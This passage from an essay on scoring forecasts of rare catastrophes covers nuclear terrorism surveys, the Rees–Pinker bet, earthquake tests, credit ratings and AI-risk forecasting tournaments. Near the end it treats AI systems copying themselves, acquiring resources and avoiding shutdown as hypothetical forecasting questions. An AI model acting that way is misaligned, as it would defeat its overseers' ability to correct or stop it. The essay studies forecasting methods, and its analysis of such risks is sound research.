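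The outcome is even weaker evidence against the separate forecasts. The nuclear median left an 80% chance of no attack in ten years, so the outcome favors a forecast that was certain of no attack by only 1.25 to 1. The five-year median of 10% is also quite compatible with no nuclear attack in that time, so Michael Krepon, one of the 85 respondents, was too hard on the group in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). He thought that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to hold up, though he admitted that he was lousy at statistics.

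Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the ten-year nuclear median scores 0.04 and the combined forecast 0.49. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. Four respondents put the ten-year nuclear risk at 100%, which receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Averaging the answers reduced the effect of these extremes. The mean forecast of 29.2% scores 0.085, while the respondents' individual scores average about 0.15 because their answers varied so much.

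Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictions poor, and in one comparison they label only answers of 0% as correct. That is too strict, because a decade without an attack is only slightly more likely under a 0% forecast than under a 5% one. More usefully, they also took the full spread of answers and gave less weight to the high ones because no attack had happened. This lowered the mean ten-year nuclear risk only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

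Other forecasters of the period committed themselves to numbers for nuclear terrorism. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, collected them, and enough time has passed to score them:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Chance of ten quiet years | Odds against the forecast, compared with a rival near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Garwin, 2007 | 10% to 20% a year, for a US or European city | 35% to 11% | 3 to 1, up to 9 to 1 |
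| William Perry, 2004 | 50% within a decade | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| Matthew Bunn, 2007 | 29% within a decade | 71% | 1.4 to 1 |
| David Albright, 2005 | Under 1% in ten years | Over 99% | About even |

Only the top of Garwin's range took serious damage, and Albright's forecast did best.

### The count of new nuclear states

Lugar's experts also forecast how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Their median was two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. The actual number was one at all three dates, because North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006 and no other country has followed. If North Korea already had a working weapon when the experts replied, the number was zero.

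These answers can be too high or too low by a measurable amount, so they are much easier to test than a probability for a single event. At least 69 of the 77 people who answered the ten-year question expected too many new nuclear states, as did at least 60 of the 63 who answered for twenty years. More than a quarter of the respondents left the twenty-year question blank.

To compare this with the attack forecasts, suppose that new nuclear states appear independently and at a steady rate. If a forecaster expects m of them in a period, the probability of exactly k is:

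m^k × e^(−m) / k!

Someone who expected four events in ten years gave the actual result, one event, a 7% chance. A rival who expected one per decade gave it a 37% chance, so the outcome favours the rival by 5 to 1. Over twenty years, where the survey's forecast was six events and the rival's was two, the odds rise to 18 to 1. Two decades, rather than centuries, were enough to come close to the usual standard for strong evidence.

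The true odds are probably lower, because one country's acquiring nuclear weapons can make others more likely to seek them. One respondent predicted that an Iranian bomb would speed up similar efforts in Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia and Algeria. Someone who expected either a cascade or almost nothing could have given an average of four and still thought a total of one quite likely. Lugar asked for a single number, so we can't tell how many respondents thought this way.

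### The spread of answers

Scouras was struck most by how little the experts agreed. Their estimates of the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. He argues that if there is one true probability, most of the experts must have missed it, whatever it is. The mean of 29% that Lugar highlighted doesn't show this disagreement. Booker and colleagues found 94 documents that quoted values from the survey, and only 14 mentioned how much the answers varied.

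Scouras also criticises Lugar for taking no steps to control common biases and for not asking respondents for their assumptions, reasoning or range of uncertainty. A question about any nuclear attack anywhere covers terrorist groups, black markets, several governments and the chance of an accident, and arguably nobody is an expert on all of these.

Some respondents seem not to have been estimating a probability. About 16% of the ten-year nuclear answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 1% in each of the neighboring ten-point ranges. Many of these people probably wrote "50%", perhaps to mean that they had no idea. If all 13 wrote exactly 50%, leaving them out would lower the mean from 29% to about 25%. Scouras noticed that individual forecasts of nuclear war and terrorism also cluster around 1% and 50%, and he suspects that people can't make finer distinctions by intuition.

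### *World at Risk*

In December 2008, a bipartisan US commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The report predicted that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission thought they were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

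The forecast has a clear deadline and a window of almost exactly five years, but "more likely than not" could mean 51% or 95%. If no such attack happened, that outcome favors a rival forecast of nearly zero by a factor of about 2 if the phrase meant 51%, and about 20 if it meant 95%.

The sarin attack in Ghouta came four months before the deadline. If rebels had carried it out, as the Syrian government claimed, it would have been an argument for scoring the forecast as correct. US criminal law applies the term "weapon of mass destruction" to ordinary bombs, and prosecutors used it in April 2013 to charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber. The forecast came true by that definition, but not on the sensible reading, because the commissioners were plainly worried about something worse than a pressure-cooker bomb.

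### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker on a biological disaster led to a worse dispute about what had happened. Rees first made the prediction in 2002, staking $1,000 on "bioerror or bioterror" killing a million people by 2020, according to Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*. By bioerror he meant an accident as harmful as a terrorist attack. Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017, with the winnings going to charity. By then the prediction was for a million casualties, which is easier to reach than a million deaths if casualties include people who fall ill. The event had to happen within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020.

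The two men explain their reasons in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker thought any extreme kind of event that had never happened before was unlikely. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a germ. Rees replied that even one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world, and that biotechnology needs only small-scale equipment that also has peaceful uses.

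COVID-19 easily passed a million casualties within six months. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so he could win only if the virus came from a laboratory. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker agreed at once to wait for better evidence.

In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley, a science writer who favours the leak theory, checked the list in December 2024. Several agencies, including the US, European and Japanese ones, had taken no position, the Chinese agency was very unlikely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. The rule came from the forecasting site Metaculus, where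 the matching question, by the user Tamay, resolved "no" in January 2025.

Pinker has therefore won under the agreed rule, but the rule mostly tested whether health agencies would speak up. He acknowledged in *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024) that his win doesn't settle the scientific question, and that a laboratory origin would have made Rees the winner. He told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 60%, so he thought he had probably lost under the original wording.

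Opinion elsewhere on the origin of COVID-19 is split. In January 2025 the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency based this on a new analysis of old intelligence and still considered both origins plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* (2026) reports that superforecasters still favour a natural origin and were about as confident in the latest poll as two years earlier. Its author had just won $250,000 by betting that they wouldn't change their minds.

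We can still score a forecast when we are unsure of the outcome, by averaging over the possibilities. If the probability of a laboratory origin is c, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of:

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p²

If a hypothetical pessimist had given Rees's event a 50% chance and an optimist had given it 5%, their expected scores would be equal at a c of 27.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. If a leak is more likely than that, the pessimist has the better expected score. At Pinker's 60%, the pessimist's expected score is 0.25 and the optimist's is 0.54, where lower is better. If c is 10%, the pessimist's is still 0.25, but the optimist's is 0.09. We have therefore learned little from the deadliest pandemic in a century about which man had the better view of biological risk, because the answer still depends on c.

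### Did the warnings prevent the attacks?

People who warn of catastrophe usually want to be wrong. Rees "fervently hoped to lose" his bet, and Lugar wanted more money and attention for controlling dangerous weapons. If governments heeded the warnings, their response may have prevented the predicted catastrophes.

Governments did a great deal to reduce the nuclear threat. A programme that Lugar and Senator Sam Nunn founded in 1991 helped destroy 6,624 Soviet nuclear warheads and remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. After the survey, world leaders held four summits on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016, and several countries gave up their stocks of highly enriched uranium.

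But the work on Soviet warheads came before the survey, so the respondents knew about it and should already have allowed for it. A forecast without conditions should also allow for measures that governments may take later. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of an attack is 50% if governments do nothing new and 10% if they act, and that the two are equally likely. The right forecast is then 30%. If governments act and no attack follows, the forecaster can fairly claim that the relevant number was 10%, provided they wrote it down beforehand. Lugar's respondents gave only an overall number, so they can cite prevention as an excuse only to the extent that governments did more than they had expected.

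*World at Risk* has a better claim to this defence, because it stated the condition in advance. But the commission weakened that claim in January 2010, when it gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly enough to a biological attack to prevent mass casualties. By its own account, then, the commission had not seen the country act with great urgency on the threat it considered most likely. Even a faster response would mostly have limited the deaths from an attack rather than stopped terrorists from attempting one.

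The defence is strongest for the forecasts of new nuclear states, because we can name the programmes and what stopped them. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and sabotage, sanctions and negotiation helped keep Iran from building a weapon through 2015. If both countries would otherwise have had the bomb by then, there would have been three new nuclear states, much closer to the median forecast of four. If prevention also explains why the forecast terrorist attacks didn't happen, there should be similar cases, such as plots that police broke up after the plotters had obtained usable material. If investigators find mainly fantasists and hoaxes, the forecasters more likely overestimated the threat.

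### Was the world lucky?

A 20% forecast allows for a quiet decade four times in five, so the median respondent doesn't need to appeal to luck. Luck matters as an explanation for the combined 70% forecast and for forecasts like Garwin's. It is a legitimate defence, but anyone can use it after any failed warning, so it needs its own evidence.

The best evidence would be attacks that nearly succeeded and failed for accidental reasons. Scouras describes one from the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. This became public only in 2002, forty years later. Close calls from 2005 to 2015 may also still be secret, so not knowing of any is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

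Even after a known close call, it is hard to say how likely catastrophe was. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or more, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war at no more than one in a hundred. Terrorist near misses are also open to interpretation. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died. This could mean that Tokyo was lucky, or that biological weapons are harder to make than the warnings suggest. To decide, we would need to know how many groups tried, how far each one got and whether they kept making the same mistakes. If a dozen groups all failed at the same technical step, that would suggest that the risk had been overestimated, whereas if they failed for unrelated, trivial reasons, it would suggest that the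 world had been lucky.

### Which warnings get remembered

The Lugar survey, *World at Risk* and Rees's bet are well known partly because they were alarming. Albright's forecast of less than 1% did better than any of them and attracted far less attention. A collection of famous warnings can make forecasters look worse than they are, even if nobody chose the warnings for having failed.

Suppose experts assess 100 dangers, each with a true risk of 10%. They put 80 of them at 5% and the other 20 at 30%, so their average is right. Newspapers report only the 20 higher forecasts, and two of those disasters happen. A reader who checks the newspapers will conclude that the experts exaggerated the risk threefold, because the reader won't see the other 80 forecasts, where eight disasters happened, twice as many as the experts expected.

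Disasters create the opposite bias. After a pandemic or a financial crash, journalists look for people who predicted it and rarely ask how many other disasters those people had predicted.

This problem affects the Lugar survey less than it affects a single warning, because the survey also includes low estimates. Of the 82 people who gave a five-year nuclear forecast, 32 put the risk at 5% or less. But worried people may have been more likely to choose careers in the field. Arms Control Wonk quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who explained the pessimism about proliferation by saying that the people interested in the question are "those inclined to be worried about it". A fairer test would list every dated forecast from a fixed set of journals and agencies, including the reassuring ones, before anyone checked what had happened.

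## Fields where five-year forecasts of rare events can be checked

Earthquake scientists have tested a fixed list of forecasts, including those of low risk. In 2000, researchers in California formed the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) working group. Rival teams then forecast earthquakes for the same five years, from January 2006 to December 2010. Credit raters and political scientists have also made enough long-range forecasts for us to learn something from their mistakes.

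### The California earthquake test

The organisers of the RELM earthquake forecasting test divided California and a strip around it into 7,682 cells, each about ten kilometres across. Each team stated how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more it expected over five years in each cell it covered, split into 41 magnitude bands. Lee, Turcotte and colleagues (2011), in *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts*, explain that the organisers chose this threshold because they could expect at least 20 such earthquakes. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer for each extra point of magnitude, so a threshold of 6 would have left only about two.

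The experiment's rules made it hard to bias the results, even by accident. Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues report in *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* that the teams agreed beforehand on the region, the source of earthquake data and the statistical tests, and that nobody could update a forecast once the five years had begun. When one team found errors in its forecast and sent a corrected version in November 2006, the organisers tested the new version only against earthquakes after that date.

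By the end of 2010, 31 target earthquakes had struck in 22 of the 7,682 cells. The average chance for a single cell was therefore about 0.3%, which is within the range of people's five-year forecasts of extinction. Five years produced enough earthquakes across all the cells to compare the teams, whereas a forecaster with only one cell would probably have waited centuries for an earthquake.

The 31 earthquakes were not all independent evidence, because Lee and colleagues could link 16 of them to a single magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico in April 2010. Some teams forecast only mainshocks, leaving out the aftershocks that a large earthquake sets off. Even the number of mainshocks is uncertain. *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) gives 17 for the five years, while *Prospective evaluation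 of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) gives 20.

### Which earthquake forecasts passed

Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, compared 17 forecasts and found that one by Agnès Helmstetter and two co-authors was the best, whether or not aftershocks were counted. Helmstetter's team mapped the small earthquakes since 1981, down to magnitude 2, and assumed that larger ones would strike in the same places. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) gives their expected total as 35.4, close to the actual 31. Another model, based on the movement of the Earth's crust, expected about 56. If that had been right, the chance of seeing 31 or fewer would have been less than one in a thousand.

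Strader and colleagues then tested the mainshock forecasts on the next five years as well. A forecast failed the test of numbers if the observed total fell among the highest or lowest 2.5% of outcomes it allowed for. They also tested two forecasts by the US Geological Survey, which the agency developed while the original test was running:

| | 2006 to 2010 | 2011 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainshocks | 17 | 12 |
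| RELM forecasts that expected too many | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Helmstetter's forecast (about 21 mainshocks) | Passed | Failed |
| The two US Geological Survey forecasts | Passed | Passed |

The best forecast of the first five years therefore failed in the second, though it would have passed with 13 mainshocks instead of 12. The Geological Survey's forecasts passed both times, but they predicted too few earthquakes when Strader and colleagues checked them against the 179 mainshocks from 1967 to 2006. Strader and colleagues conclude that five years is too short to judge these forecasts' long-term reliability.

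Earthquake forecasts are hard to check partly because earthquakes come in clusters. California had averaged 10.6 mainshocks every two and a half years since 1932, with a standard deviation of 10.0. If the mainshocks had been independent and the rate steady, the standard deviation would have been about 3.3. A few quiet years are therefore weaker evidence against a forecast than the standard test assumes.

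Five years was too short to show which models were best at forecasting large earthquakes. Only four mainshocks reached magnitude 6 in the decade to 2015, which Strader and colleagues say was too few to assess anyone's forecasts of such earthquakes. A team could have forecast thousands of moderate earthquakes correctly and still have been wrong about a large, destructive one.

### A one-in-six-million forecast that failed

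Some cells allowed a check on extremely low probabilities. In June 2007 a magnitude 5.0 earthquake struck off the coast of northern California, in a cell that Stefan Wiemer and Danijel Schorlemmer's model had given a chance of about one in six million. (Lee and colleagues had rescaled all the forecasts to the same total, which barely changes this number.) Even if the model had given all 7,682 cells a chance that low, the chance of an earthquake in any of them would have been only about 1 in 800. So the model was almost certainly overconfident about the cells where it considered earthquakes least likely.

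Lee and colleagues compared seven forecasts and found that the Wiemer and Schorlemmer model's rank depended on the scoring method. It came second by the average probability given to the 22 cells with earthquakes, but fifth on a logarithmic score, where the single cell off the coast accounts for nearly two thirds of its deficit to the winner. A third method, which counted how often each model gave a cell the highest probability, ranked neither that winner nor the Wiemer and Schorlemmer model first. Lee and colleagues conclude that there is no best way to score such a test, and recommend using several.

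The failure shows that we can catch an error in a one-in-a-million forecast within five years if the forecaster makes enough similar forecasts. Superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2030 a probability within a factor of about six of the one the model gave that cell. But their forecast covers only one planet, so we can't check it against outcomes in many similar cases.

Follow-up work also showed how easily a good fit to past data can mislead. After 2010, researchers combined Helmstetter's model with others to make 16 hybrids, which they tuned to the 31 earthquakes. Five of the hybrids did significantly better than the original on those same earthquakes. Bayona and colleagues then tested the hybrids on 40 new earthquakes from 2011 to 2020, and none was significantly better than the original. Anyone who picks a reference class for extinction because it fits history well runs the same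 risk, and has no new cases to test the choice against.

### How top credit ratings failed

Clusters did far more damage in finance. A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay. Standard & Poor's and Fitch rate debts by the chance of default, while Moody's also allows for how much investors would lose (MacKenzie 2011, *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*). Many investors took the top grade, AAA, to mean practically no risk.

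The worst failures involved collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many debts and divides the income into slices called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only when the tranches below it have nothing left. The top tranche of a pool of mediocre loans can therefore look extremely safe, provided the loans don't all default together.

Here is an invented pool of 100 equal loans. Each has a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, nothing is recovered from the ones that do, and the top tranche loses money if more than 20 default. In the second and third rows a housing slump may occur, in which each loan has a 30% chance of defaulting. The chance in normal times is slightly lower, so that the overall figure stays at 5%:

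| Assumption | Chance that a given loan defaults | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Loans default independently | 5% | 1 in 48 million |
| 1% chance of a slump | 5% | 1 in 100 |
| 5% chance of a slump | 5% | 1 in 20 |

The rater can be exactly right about every loan and still underestimate the risk to the top tranche by a factor of almost half a million in the second row, or more than two million in the third. Past data may not reveal the mistake, because if there is a 1% chance of a slump in each five-year period, there is a 90% chance that fifty years of records contain none.

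Many CDOs before 2008 added a second round of pooling. They pooled the lower tranches of mortgage securities, each backed by its own pool of loans. Suppose each of 100 such tranches fails if more than 10 of the 100 loans behind it default. If all the loans are independent, a tranche has a 1.1% chance of failing, and the chance that more than 20 tranches fail is less than one in ten billion billion. But in a slump, practically all of them fail at once. If the chance of a slump is 5%, the real risk stays at about 5%, even though the second round of pooling lowers the risk calculated by assuming independence by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

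Rating agencies' CDO models allowed for correlated defaults, but an analyst had to choose the correlation, which nobody could observe directly. According to MacKenzie, all three main agencies split the work between two groups. One rated the mortgage securities, using methods that had grown out of concern about early repayment rather than default. The other took those ratings as given and analysed the CDO much like one made of company debts. Neither group was well placed to assess how a national fall in house prices would affect all the mortgage securities at once.

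### What happened to the securities

The results came within a few years. By 2009 Standard & Poor's had downgraded 27% of the $2.5 trillion in American mortgage securities from 2005 to 2007 that it had originally rated AAA. IFR's *The road to credibility*, from the financial trade press, reports that 328 of 730 (45%) American CDOs built from such mortgage securities and similar ones had suffered an event of default, including 78% of those issued in 2007. An event of default is a breach of a deal's terms, which can happen before the top tranche misses a payment, so the CDO figures overstate the default rate of AAA tranches.

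More reassuringly, the same article reports that only 0.7% of the securities of this general kind that Standard & Poor's had rated AAA worldwide over thirty years had defaulted. Both numbers can be right, because the larger group includes many car loans, credit card debts and older mortgages. A forecaster's record can look well calibrated overall while one kind of forecast is disastrously wrong, and this is most likely to happen with a new and unfamiliar kind.

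Errors in the models explain only part of the ratings' failure. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs rated by one of the main agencies. On average, the agency rated 12 percentage points more of each deal AAA than its own model supported. The deals with the largest adjustments were more likely to be downgraded later. Before April 2007, over 90% of the AAA tranches met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had strictly applied its model and default standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, several grades lower.

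Banks also had free access to the rating software and could redesign a deal until it earned the rating they wanted. If a model overrates some deals and underrates others, this process favours the overrated ones. The ratings then changed the market they described. MacKenzie argues that demand for mortgage securities to put into CDOs encouraged lenders to relax their standards, so new loans were worse than those in the historical data.

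Extinction forecasts can also change the risk they estimate, even though banks don't redesign deals around them. If a government reads that the risk from AI is one in a million and drops its safety rules as a result, the forecast may no longer be accurate.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Political forecasts provide fewer cases than earthquakes or mortgages, but they cover events more like those people fear could lead to extinction. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters gave the probability that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last questions came due in 2022.

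The study covered things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at forecasting changes to borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts got longer, and fell faster for borders, where expertise had not helped even in the short run. This is some evidence that expert knowledge can remain useful for decades, at least when the subject changes slowly and depends on things specialists can study, such as reactors and weapons programmes.

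Borders were probably harder to forecast because the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up within five years of the first forecasts. A forecaster relying on the previous few decades in Europe would have expected hardly any change. The three break-ups also had a common cause in the collapse of communist rule, so a forecaster in 1988 could easily have been wrong about all of them together.

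Beating generalists doesn't guarantee beating a simple base rate. An expert who names the dangerous countries correctly will usually also name some that turn out to be harmless, and these false alarms have a cost. In the following invented example, two of 20 countries acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years. One forecaster knows the base rate and gives every country 10%. The expert gives 60% to five countries and 2% to the other fifteen. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better:

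| What happens | Base-rate forecaster | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Both new nuclear states are among the expert's five | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| Only one of them is | 0.090 | 0.128 |
| A third country from the five also gets the bomb | 0.130 | 0.060 |

In the first row, the expert wins despite having more false alarms than hits. In the second, one surprise reverses the result. In the last row, the expert made the same forecasts as in the first, but one false alarm became a hit, which more than tripled the lead.

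Tetlock and his co-authors did something similar with their real forecasts by rescoring them under hypothetical histories. The specialists' advantage grew if Iran was assumed to have acquired the bomb before 2022, presumably because specialists had taken that danger more seriously. It disappeared if a nuclear war was assumed to have happened before 2022. So even with a quarter of a century of results, the ranking of the forecasters depends on whether one large, unlikely event happened to occur, although their reasoning would have been the same either way.

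The Lugar survey shows that a group can be good at ranking countries by how likely they are to acquire nuclear weapons and still overestimate how many will. Its experts expected about four new nuclear states in ten years, and at most one appeared. For extinction, only the overall probability matters, because there is just one planet and so no set of cases to rank.

### How many events a test needs

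A study of electricity prices shows what goes wrong when researchers plan a test by the calendar. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied whether an AI model that reads official market notices could improve forecasts of sudden price rises in Australia. They fixed their methods in advance and set aside 64 days, from August to October 2026, for a single final test. Forecasting every 15 minutes in five regions gave them 30,720 forecasts for each of two time horizons.

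An early projection suggested 20 to 34 price spikes in that period, but there were five, on three days. A spike followed 14% of the 24-hour forecasts in the development data, compared with 1.6% in the final test. Lin and colleagues therefore could neither confirm nor rule out an improvement at the 24-hour horizon, despite having tens of thousands of forecasts.

They conclude that researchers should size a test of rare events by the number of events they expect, not by its length in days, and should count those events by the same definition the test uses. Their own projection had used a different definition of a spike. They drew this lesson from one disappointing result and had not set out to test it, but the arithmetic supports it, and the RELM organisers had followed the same principle when they set their threshold at magnitude 4.95.

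The advice can still fail because the expected number may be wrong. Prices happened to be calm, so even a projection with the right definition might have been too high. Where possible, it would be safer to run a test until a set number of events have occurred. Events that come in clusters need a higher target, since five spikes on three days provide less evidence than five on separate days.

By this principle, even if humanity could somehow start again after each extinction, reaching the 20 expected events that the RELM organisers wanted would take almost 2,000 years at a risk of 5.1% per five-year window, and 100 million years at one in a million per window. Rejecting the 5.1% estimate using only windows without an extinction would still take the 285 years calculated earlier.

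### What extinction forecasters can borrow

The RELM teams forecast earthquakes in thousands of comparable cells, and scientists could use the results afterwards. Serafini and colleagues note that the makers of California's official earthquake hazard map adopted the winning approach because it had performed so well. The rating agency in Griffin and Tang's study began to apply its stated AAA standard to most new CDOs around April 2007, too late for investors who already owned older ones. Extinction can happen only once, and no forecaster would survive it to correct a method that had underestimated the risk.

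The process behind California's earthquakes is also fairly stable. The plates will move at much the same speed in the 2030s as in the 1980s, so records of earthquakes from forty years ago remain useful. Mortgage lending was less stable, and people took false reassurance from an enormous amount of data about it. Forecasting AI is more like forecasting mortgages, since the AI systems people worry about differ from any that a record could cover. More cases would help less than they do in California if each involved a different technology.

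The success of Helmstetter's forecast isn't a reason to trust extinction forecasts. It depended on a well-tested relationship between small earthquakes and large ones, and nobody has established a similar relationship between, say, minor AI accidents and human extinction. The specialists' advantage on nuclear proliferation may not carry over to extinction either. The same study found no such advantage on borders, and we have no results showing which of the two subjects extinction resembles.

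The practices that made the earthquake test fair are easier to copy, and they don't require an extinction. Organisers of extinction tournaments can fix definitions and data sources in advance, keep the original forecasts, and score revised forecasts only on events that happen after the revision. They can also ask forecasters how many events they expect on related questions before deciding how long a test should run.

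The credit ratings show that a very small probability can depend on the assumption that risks are independent. Some participants in the 2022 tournament thought extinction unlikely because isolated groups would survive almost any disaster. Suppose humanity lived in 100 separate regions, and a disaster had a 90% chance of killing everyone in each. The chance of extinction would be about 1 in 38,000 if the regions' fates were independent, but 90% if one cause decided them all together. The argument from isolated groups is therefore much stronger against a disease that spreads by chance contact than against an AI that deliberately looks for survivors.

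## Questions asked in place of extinction

Extinction forecasters have only one planet to forecast, unlike the earthquake teams, which had thousands of cells. Some researchers therefore ask about something else, such as an early sign of danger, a smaller disaster, another group's opinion or the next step in AI progress. People will be alive to use the answers. But to use those answers to forecast extinction, a forecaster needs an assumption that they don't test.

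### What an early sign is worth

A useful early sign is a short-run question whose answer would change a long-run forecast. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, an imaginary forecaster who puts the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%. Her forecast if it doesn't follows from these numbers, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%:

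(20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% = 15.7%

The logarithmic score gives a measure of how much she would learn. If she kept saying 20% after the answer had changed her mind, she would pay that score's expected cost for stating the wrong probability. The average of this cost over the possible answers is the question's value of information:

| | AI shows these abilities | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 35% | 65% |
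| Alice's new forecast for 2100 | 28% | 15.7% |
| Cost of still saying 20% | 0.018 | 0.006 |

The weighted average is 0.0104. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.500 to Alice, so this question is worth about 2% as much. Five years without a catastrophe would be worth far less. Suppose she puts 1 percentage point of her 20% in the next five years. If they pass safely, her forecast for 2100 will fall to 19.2%. By the same measure, that change is worth 0.0002, about a fiftieth as much as the question about AI's abilities.

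All this depends on Alice's opinion of what the sign would mean. If AI that copies itself turns out to have nothing to do with catastrophe, the question will have the same calculated value but will mislead her. Doctors can follow patients to check whether a symptom precedes a disease, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes to study.

People with very low forecasts also can't expect any sign to change their forecasts much. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%, since a higher chance would imply a current forecast above 0.1%. Asking about many signs at once helps only if they are fairly independent. In 2022 Karger and colleagues recommended looking for signs that are closely linked to the long-run outcome but only loosely to one another.

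### Two groups look for questions that would change their minds

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and his co-authors ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would bring them closer. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

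The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small movement came partly from the news, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

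The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible questions, nearly all to be settled by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising few dozen. The question most likely to reduce the disagreement between sceptics and concerned participants was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could, outside the laboratory, replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

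Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. These are the forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 for the pair in the middle:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If the testers find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 19.4% | 0.20% | 19.2 |

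A "yes" would widen the gap between these two participants, because the concerned one would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. The question narrows the gap on average only because both expect a "no", which would make the concerned participant slightly less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap after the answer at 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than before, and this was the best question they found. (Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7.) Several surprising answers together might reduce the disagreement more, but nobody asked the participants how they would respond to combinations.

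Each group's most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. The concerned group wanted to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. These questions are a little circular, since the superforecasters and researchers would need other evidence to change their minds. The next most informative question for the concerned group was about a long declared war between major powers, and for the sceptics it was about technology that could kill everyone. Average US economic growth of 4% a year up to 2030 would have made no difference to the median member of either group.

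Much of the dispute was about dates. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. A sceptic who expects the danger centuries from now has little reason to change their mind over what happens by 2030.

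### Chaining the signs together

A conditional tree joins several early signs in a sequence, each making the next more or less likely. To build such trees for *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that would change their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100, usually one event for each of three earlier dates. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, if necessary assuming that an earlier one had happened.

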